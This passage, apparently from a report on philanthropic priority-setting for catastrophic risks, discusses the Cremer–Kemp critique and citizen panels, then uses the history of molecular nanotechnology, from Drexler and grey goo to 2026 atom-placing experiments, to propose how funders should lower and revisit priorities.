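Kemp had written an earlier criticism with Carla Zoe Cremer. When they posted the first version in December 2021, both worked in the field, Cremer at the Oxford institute and Kemp at the Cambridge centre. They argued that a small, like-minded group with wealthy backers was making choices for humanity that most people might reject.

Cremer and Kemp call the group's outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. The goal of total utilitarianism is the largest possible sum of well-being, and under strong longtermism, effects on the far future can take priority over effects on people alive today. A billion years of peaceful and fair human life without major technological progress could count as an existential catastrophe under the original definition of existential risk. Cremer and Kemp suspect that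 most people would not put such a future in the same category as extinction.

An invented example shows how such values can determine a grant. One project reduces the chance of a disaster that kills 800 million people by 0.1 percentage points. Another, at the same cost, reduces the chance of extinction by 0.005 points. With 8 billion people alive, the first saves 800,000 lives on average and the second 400,000. But if extinction would also prevent the lives of the 500 trillion future people in Carl Sagan's estimate, the second project protects another

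500 trillion × 0.00005 = 25 billion

lives. It becomes the better choice as soon as a future life counts for more than about 1/60,000 of a present one, assuming the smaller disaster doesn't affect how many people live later. Two funders could agree on every probability and still choose differently, and no forecaster could settle the matter for them.

Cremer and Kemp also dispute the factual assumption that nobody can stop a powerful technology. This assumption leads researchers to recommend changing the order in which technologies arrive. Cremer and Kemp doubt that planners can predict which future technologies will be dangerous, or that fine-tuning the order is any easier than a ban. They cite the 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research. The treaty shows that states can sometimes hold back, but demand for AI is much stronger than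 demand for weather modification.

Policies meant to prevent catastrophe can also cause harm. Governments often use emergencies to take powers they later keep. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which heavier use of emergency powers was associated with more deaths, even after accounting for the disaster's severity. They see Bostrom's discussion of worldwide surveillance as an invitation to aspiring autocrats.

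The criticism that few people control the money still has force. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, with just over $200 million coming from donors other than Good Ventures. Roughly four fifths therefore came from Good Ventures, the foundation set up by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The share from other donors is growing, but new donors who hire the same advisers may add money without adding a different point of view.

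The moral criticism is weaker against some priorities than others. Shulman and Thornley counted only the lives of present-day Americans and still found that preventing catastrophes was worth the cost. Someone who rejects every part of the techno-utopian approach can support air filters and outbreak monitoring. The criticism matters more for projects that look good only because they might prevent extinction, such as a refuge for a few thousand survivors.

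Cremer and Kemp want researchers to state their moral assumptions and to include people with different values. They also want assemblies of ordinary citizens to consider the resulting policies before governments adopt them. They argue that diverse groups make better decisions, and cite models in which a varied group outperforms a more uniform one whose members are individually more accurate. The forecasting tournament gives their argument some support, since the median forecast was much better than a typical individual's. But the participants were experts and practised forecasters, so the result is not evidence that a random group would do as well.

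### Responsible innovation

Another tradition had already developed ways to give outsiders a say in research. In 2013 Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten described four dimensions of responsible innovation. Anticipation means asking what a technology might do, including its unintended effects. Inclusion means involving the people it would affect. Reflection means scientists and funders examining their own assumptions, and responsiveness means changing or stopping the work because of what they learn.

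A British geoengineering project tested the approach in 2011. Engineers planned to pump water through a hose to a balloon one kilometre up, as a step towards spraying reflective particles much higher in the atmosphere. The water was harmless. Before releasing the money for the test, the research council asked an independent panel to consider the project's wider effects as well as its safety. The panel wanted the team to do more to consult the public and think through future uses, and the council postponed the test. The team cancelled it in 2012, partly because of concerns about a patent application.

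The panel had influence because it reviewed the project before the council released the money. That is the main practical lesson for a foundation, which controls the timing of its grants. This kind of review is slower than a 12-day approval, and it has much less influence on a company that pays for its own research. It also covers one project at a time, so a funder could not use it alone to decide how to divide money between AI and biology.

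### Replies to the democratic case

Few people have the expertise to judge whether a new alignment method works, and a weekend's briefing won't give it to a citizen. The public's estimates of extinction risk also vary so much with a survey's wording that a funder would be unwise to base its budget on them. This is a good argument against asking the public for probabilities, but not against asking what outcomes people most want to avoid.

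People may also neglect dangers they have never experienced. Jonathan Wiener, whose work Jehn and colleagues summarise, calls this the "tragedy of the uncommons". An event that has never happened doesn't come easily to mind, and a huge death toll can move people less than the story of one victim. Cremer and Kemp reply that the public is often more cautious than its government. Surveys find little support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change, and citizens' assemblies on climate have recommended far-reaching measures. With genetically modified food, critics often complain that the public worries too much.

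These examples show that people can take a danger seriously once they know about it. They are weaker evidence that people would notice a danger specialists have only just discovered. Hardly any member of the public could have named mirror bacteria as a danger in 2023. Specialists therefore need the freedom to investigate before anyone votes, and a funder who requires wide agreement for every grant will rarely support a neglected cause.

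Open discussion can also spread dangerous information, as the forecasting tournament's funders feared, but secrecy has drawbacks too. Cremer and Kemp argue that secrecy about nuclear weapons weakened democratic control of the American military without clearly stopping other countries from getting the bomb. The people who decide what is too dangerous to publish are also often the people whose plans publication would expose to criticism.

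### A procedure that combines both

A foundation with $100 million a year could give questions of fact to specialists and questions of value to citizens:

1. Specialists estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how much each proposed programme would reduce it. They give ranges and state their evidence.
2. A panel of 50 people, chosen by lot, hears from specialists who disagree. It decides how much weight to give future generations, how to compare a smaller disaster with extinction, and which side effects, such as surveillance, are unacceptable.
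3. A few outside experts see any technical details that are too dangerous for the panel, and tell it whether the public summary is fair.
4. Staff apply the panel's weights to the specialists' estimates and publish the resulting budget. The board can overrule it, but must explain why in writing.
5. Staff keep $20 million to spend on urgent or unusual projects without the panel's approval, and report on them afterwards.

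For the two invented projects above, the panel would only have to say whether future lives count for enough to favour the project that guards against extinction. It would not have to estimate any probabilities, nor would it need instructions for making a virus, because it would be judging which risks people should accept. Even if the panel cost $1 million a year, that would be 1% of the budget.

A panel of 50 is large enough to include most views that are at all common. If one person in ten holds a view, the chance that a random panel includes nobody who holds it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the panel represents only the population the foundation draws it from. A panel of Americans would not represent the other 95% or so of humanity, so a funder concerned with global risks would need panels in several countries.

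The people who write the briefings could also steer the outcome. To check for this, the foundation could run two panels drawn from the same population, with a different team briefing each. If the panels chose very different weights, the briefings may have shaped the result, and the foundation should not present either answer as what the public wants.

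## Revising priorities when forecasts fail: the case of nanotechnology

In 2008, participants at an Oxford conference on catastrophic risk thought nanotechnology weapons were as likely as superintelligent AI to cause human extinction by 2100. Many later lists of dangerous technologies leave nanotechnology out or mention it only under another heading. No experiment in the intervening years had shown that the dangerous form of nanotechnology was harmless or impossible. Most people stopped paying attention to it, which is a bad way to lower a priority even if it deserved to be lowered.

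### Molecular manufacturing and grey goo

In 1981 the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could design protein molecules and use them to build machinery that positions other molecules with atomic precision. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* made the idea famous, and his *Nanosystems* (1992) worked out the physics of a more limited version, now usually called atomically precise manufacturing. A desktop "nanofactory" would take in simple molecules containing elements such as carbon, oxygen and silicon. Rows of tiny machines would bring reactive molecules together in a set order, and larger machines would join the resulting parts into finished goods. A data file would specify the product, as with a 3D printer.

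A nanofactory could also make the parts for another nanofactory. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix, co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, said that a factory able to copy itself in a day could become a billion factories in a month (thirty doublings give about 1.07 billion).

The fear that caught the public's imagination was "grey goo", tiny self-copying machines that would outcompete living things and turn the Earth's resources into more of themselves. Phoenix thought this was a long way off, because each machine would need to carry its own factory, a processor for raw materials, a computer and some way to gather what it needed, all in a body too small to clean up easily. He saw no practical use for such a machine but expected someone to try to make one eventually. Drexler thought grey goo could not happen by accident,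 because the machinery in a nanofactory would be nothing like a free-living organism. Both men came to worry more about people using nanofactories to make weapons.

### The first safety programme

In February 1999 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promoted Drexler's ideas, held a three-day workshop in Monterey, California, to draft safety rules. The sixth version of those rules, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), advises against any self-copying machine that could evolve or use living things as raw material, and describes two safeguards for other self-copying machines. In a "broadcast architecture", the machine stores no instructions and works only while it receives encrypted ones from outside. In a "vitamin architecture", it depends on a substance that does not occur in nature, so it would stop working if it escaped.

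Bill Joy's essay appeared while the participants were still debating whether the guidelines were ready for wide publication. The environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama later joined his call for a moratorium, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004). The guidelines opposed a moratorium. Jacobstein argued that a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. Joy still contributed to a later draft, suggesting that developers be required to buy insurance.

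The guidelines were modelled on the American rules on recombinant DNA, but those rules covered experiments that biologists could already do, whereas nobody in 1999 could build a molecular replicator. Under the 2006 version, researchers, companies and governments were to score their own compliance from 0 to 5. Jacobstein acknowledged that openly discussing long-term risks and possible regulation had made it harder to get organisations to adopt the guidelines.

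The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology concentrated on the risk of war. A country with a lead in nanofactories might multiply its weapons so quickly that its rivals could never catch up, and a rival that foresaw this might attack first. By 2014, Phoenix had reversed his position on how to reduce this danger, and preferred gradual, public development by hobbyists and academics to a secret government project.

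### The dispute over feasibility

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, who debated him in *Chemical & Engineering News*. One objection, which became known as the "sticky fingers" problem, was that a tool that picks up an atom may bond to it too strongly to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed picking up atoms with fingers. His machines would guide reactive molecules into place, and ordinary chemistry would do the bonding. He also denied claiming that an assembler could build any object whatever.

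Living cells seem to support Drexler, since they contain molecular machines that build proteins with atomic precision. But a speaker at a 2005 debate (*NanoDebate*, 2005) objected that these machines work on a different principle. At that scale, inertia hardly matters and random collisions with surrounding molecules constantly jostle everything. Cells therefore show that some molecular manufacturing is possible, but are much weaker evidence for a factory of stiff gears and conveyor belts.

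Two official reports reached different conclusions. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported in 2004 that they had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible. In a 2006 report to Congress, the US National Academies identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time." They recommended funding experiments.

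The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) explains that the British report discussed the subject on only two pages and seemed to address Drexler's earlier, looser proposal. The American report gave it four pages. A planner would have been wrong to read the British report as proof of impossibility or the American report as an endorsement.

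### How the word changed its meaning

Meanwhile, the meaning of "nanotechnology" changed. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative defines it as understanding and controlling matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, which covers computer chips, coatings and drug particles. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler complains that the term "got hijacked" to fund research on such materials. Phoenix's explanation was that leaders of the new field opposed the idea of molecular factories because they feared that talk of the dangers would cost them their funding. He thought this opposition, along with doubts about feasibility, had harmed the careers of scientists who worked on the idea.

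Public safety research followed the new meaning of nanotechnology. Particles this small can enter the lungs and may pass from the blood into the brain, so toxicologists had a real and immediate problem to study. Their research led to recommended exposure limits for workers. In 2011 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommended a limit of 0.3 milligrams per cubic metre of air for ultrafine titanium dioxide, a common white pigment. This was one-eighth of its limit for larger particles of the same substance. In 2013 it recommended a far lower limit for carbon nanotubes, one microgram per cubic metre, after studies found that they damaged animals' lungs.

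The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) gives the programme's size. Safety falls under the budget category "Responsible development".

| | 2024, actual | 2025, estimated | 2026, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| All federal nanotechnology research | $2,248 million | $2,122 million | $1,449 million |
| Responsible development | $53.9 million | $49.1 million | $15.5 million |
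| Share of the total | 2.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| NIOSH's part | $10.5 million | $8.0 million | Nothing |

The 2026 budget request would cut funding for responsible development by 71% from its 2024 level, and total nanotechnology research funding by 36%. It would also end nanotechnology funding for the agency that set those exposure limits. This would be a serious loss for factory workers, but it has almost no bearing on molecular manufacturing.

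The shared name can badly mislead anyone estimating how neglected a field is. By one estimate, about one full-time person was working on strategy for advanced nanotechnology in 2022. If that person cost $200,000 a year, a planner who looked up "nanotechnology safety" and found $53.9 million would overstate spending on this work by a factor of about 270.

### What Open Philanthropy found in 2015

Open Philanthropy looked into atomically precise manufacturing because some surveys of catastrophic risk included it and few funders seemed interested. Its researcher, Nick Beckstead, relied mainly on conversations with five people: Drexler, Phoenix, the physicists Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty, and Adam Marblestone, a scientific adviser to the funder. Beckstead disclosed that he had worked with Drexler at Oxford. He also explained that he had relied heavily on Drexler's views because so few others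 had worked on the subject.

The five generally thought some form of the technology was possible in principle, but they disagreed about how much. Moriarty expected it to work with only a limited range of materials. Jones doubted that anyone could get from soft, protein-like machines to hard ones, as Drexler proposed, though he could not rule it out. Drexler and Phoenix thought a dangerous version might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three expected it to take longer. That decade has passed without a nanofactory, but the forecast was never really tested because the investment never came.

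Open Philanthropy's main concern about weapons was that nanofactories might make it much easier to produce centrifuges for enriching uranium and new kinds of drones. It was unsure whether grey goo was possible or whether anyone would want to make it. It did not consider the technology a significant risk at the time. The interviewees thought a careful observer was extremely unlikely to be taken by surprise unless a government developed the technology in secret.

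The harder problem was finding something useful to fund. Jones thought about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field, but that growth might bring the danger closer. Policy research might achieve little while experts still disagreed about feasibility, and there was no technical safety agenda to support. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler mainly suggested building nanofactories that could make only a narrow range of harmless products. He thought that ensuring everyone did so would be mainly an institutional problem, and that existing policy offered no effective way to stop a country from developing its own.

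Beckstead also listed the option of monitoring progress and doing more when the technology came closer. This was sensible, but the published write-up named no one to do the monitoring and set no date for revisiting the question.

### The case for a few people

*My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (Snodin, 2022) is the most detailed later assessment. Snodin, then at Rethink Priorities, considered any nanoscale technology that could make a wide range of high-performance products for $1,000 or less per kilogram, with a kilogram of machinery making a kilogram of goods within three days. He put the chance that such a technology is possible at all at 20–70%.

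He then estimated the chance that it would arrive by 2040. One route was ordinary research, to which he gave 1–2%. The other ran through "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He gave a 16% chance that such AI would arrive by 2040, a 50% chance that the nanotechnology was feasible, and a 40% chance that AI would then lead to it before 2040:

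0.16 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 3%.

Together the two routes came to 4–5%. Snodin called these numbers very made up and unstable, but they depend most on the assumed chance of transformative AI. Raising that chance to 50%, which many people would now consider reasonable, lifts the second route to 10%. It lowers the first to about 1%, because fewer futures remain in which ordinary research produces the technology without such AI. The total more than doubles, but nearly all of it now depends on AI. Snodin thought planning for nanotechnology would probably be much less useful in that case, because so much else would be changing at once.

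He recommended having two or three people spend at least half their time on the subject within three years. They could work out what to do if the technology were coming in ten years, or identify the most relevant laboratories and watch them. He opposed speeding up the technology and warned that hype could do so. He thought it particularly unwise to emphasise military uses, because this might push development towards dangerous applications.

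80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* draws heavily on Snodin and suggests that at least two or three people work on the problem full time. It rates the problem "sometimes recommended", below the top priorities, because 80,000 Hours knows of fewer good opportunities in this area. Another version of the profile makes much the same argument but gives a higher rating, "potentially top depending on fit". A funder who changes a rating should record the evidence that prompted the change, so that the next reviewer doesn't have to start again.

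### What had changed by 2026

Drexler, nanotechnology's best-known advocate, now thinks AI has removed the obstacle that held up his original plan. Designing proteins was extremely difficult for 40 years, until programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape, made it far easier. He still expects a long chain of developments, whose pace will depend on AI. But he now considers nanotechnology less important than it might seem, and less important than AI, because he expects AI to bring advances in robotics and automated research with broadly similar effects.

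The most impressive laboratory results came from a route that both Drexler and Snodin had thought less promising. It uses a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can image and move single atoms. In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, reported placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a silicon chip (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). Their co-authors include Ralph Merkle, who attended the 1999 workshop, and Robert Freitas, who reviewed the guidelines.

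They first removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip's surface to create a reactive spot. They positioned the spot over a "molecular tool", a molecule holding two carbon atoms at its tip, and moved the two together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the carbon bonded to the silicon. When they pulled the tool away, its bond to the carbon broke, leaving both carbon atoms on the silicon. Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) says this seems to avoid the sticky fingers problem, since nothing has to grip an atom and release it.

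The team built an X from 18 carbon atoms and attached new carbon pairs to ones already in place. In a four-step sequence that put eight carbon atoms side by side, the steps succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time. If those rates are independent, the whole sequence works about 70% of the time. A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), describes a redesigned tool that removes silicon atoms. It worked in all 63 attempts at −269°C and all 100 at −196°C. However, 100 successes in 100 attempts are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3%. That rate would ruin most products that need a few hundred steps, unless the machine could correct its mistakes.

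These results settle a narrow part of the dispute with Smalley, because people can now build small structures by mechanically guided chemistry. They are weak evidence about nanofactories. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so one microscope placing two atoms every second would need about 800 trillion years to assemble that gram. Drexler always proposed using vast numbers of much faster machines, but nobody has built such a machine.

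AI is also starting to do some of this work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (September 2026) reported that Oak Ridge National Laboratory had developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. If such systems could run many instruments day and night, they would remove one reason for slow progress, but making even a gram of material with microscopes would still be impractical.

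### Wasted effort or cheap insurance?

One reading of this history is that the early attention was wasted. The people who wrote rules for replicators in 1999 were regulating machines that still do not exist. Talk of grey goo also did harm, if Phoenix is right that it turned the field's leaders against molecular manufacturing. Open Philanthropy heard that people who study responsible innovation see the episode as a warning against focusing on the distant future. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024) complained that older, speculative papers still dominated the literature.

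The other reading is that the effort was cheap insurance, which isn't a waste of money just because the harm didn't occur. The Foresight Institute, the largest of the organisations involved, had revenue of $814,135 in 2013. Twenty years at that level would cost about $16 million, less than a third of what the US government spent on responsible nanotechnology in 2024.

The insurance argument is right about the money, but it would be stronger if the early work had produced more lasting results. That work drew some useful distinctions, above all between a factory that makes many copies of a product and a machine that copies itself, but it did not create a technical research programme or a group responsible for monitoring the technology over time. It also damaged credibility, though nobody can say by how much. The attention was probably justified, but a quieter effort with more research and less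 science fiction would have been more worthwhile.

Some of these ideas have counterparts in AI. Drexler's restricted nanofactory resembles an AI model trained without dangerous skills. A broadcast architecture resembles keeping a model on the developer's own servers so that nobody can run it without permission. The 2017 Asilomar principles called for strict control of AI systems that copy themselves, much as the Foresight guidelines had for molecular machines. AI researchers could easily have thought of these ideas themselves, so the resemblance does not prove borrowing.

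Like "nanotechnology", the term "AI safety" covers different problems, such as preventing a chatbot from giving bad medical advice and preventing a system from escaping human control. A government could spend heavily on the first and believe it had covered the second, as happened with nanoparticles and nanofactories. Separate budget lines would show whether the second was being neglected. AI has an advantage that nanotechnology lacked, because developers are already building and selling the systems and safety rules can apply to their everyday work.

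### A procedure for reviewing priorities

A funder who lowers a priority should decide at the same time what would raise it again. Otherwise, a change in fashion or a single exciting news story will determine when it rises. The warning signs should be specific enough that two people who disagree about the danger would still agree on whether one had appeared. "Rapid progress" is too vague for this. 80,000 Hours gives the example of commercial research groups forming around the technology, but this is also somewhat unclear as a sign, because companies were already working on it when Snodin wrote.

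For nanotechnology, the list might look like this.

| Sign | Position in late 2026 | What the funder would do |
|---|---|---|
| An independent laboratory repeats the carbon-placing experiments | One company has reported them | Hold a review within three months |
| A machine places 1,000 building blocks in a row, correcting its own errors | Sequences of about ten, in extreme cold | Hire several specialists |
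| A molecular machine makes a working copy of one of its own main parts | No published case | Treat as a major priority and brief governments |
| Spending aimed at the technology passes $100 million a year | $10–100 million, on Snodin's 2022 guess | Find out who is paying and why |
| Leading researchers suddenly stop publishing | The Ottawa company published two papers in 2026 | Ask them why, and alert officials |

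The funder also needs criteria for lowering the priority further, such as five years without anyone building a longer or more complex structure, or a convincing demonstration that errors build up faster than any machine could correct them. Without such criteria, a technology can stay on the list indefinitely, since nobody can prove that it will never work.

Somebody then has to watch for the signs. Three specialists working half time, at a full-time cost of $200,000 each, would cost $300,000 a year, or 0.3% of a $100 million budget. They could also cover other neglected technologies. People whose jobs depend on a danger may be slow to report that it has faded, and enthusiasts may see breakthroughs that aren't there, so the specialists should report only whether a sign has appeared, and someone else should decide what to do about it. Their reports should be factual and fairly low-key, given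 Snodin's worry about publicity.

How often priorities are reviewed should depend on how long a response would take. Suppose a funder needs four years to train specialists and help governments agree on rules, and a warning sign would normally appear 20 years before a dangerous product. A review every five years would leave plenty of time. But if AI made the research five times faster, the 20 years would shrink to four, and the product could arrive before the next review. Faster research therefore requires watching for earlier signs and reviewing priorities more often, even for a technology that still looks remote.

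None of the signs on this list had clearly appeared by late 2026, so nanotechnology should stay well below AI and biosecurity in priority. The Ottawa experiments are still a good reason to appoint the watchers now and hold the first review by the end of 2027. If another laboratory repeats the results before then, the review should happen sooner. If none has, the funder can keep paying the watchers and set a date for the next review.
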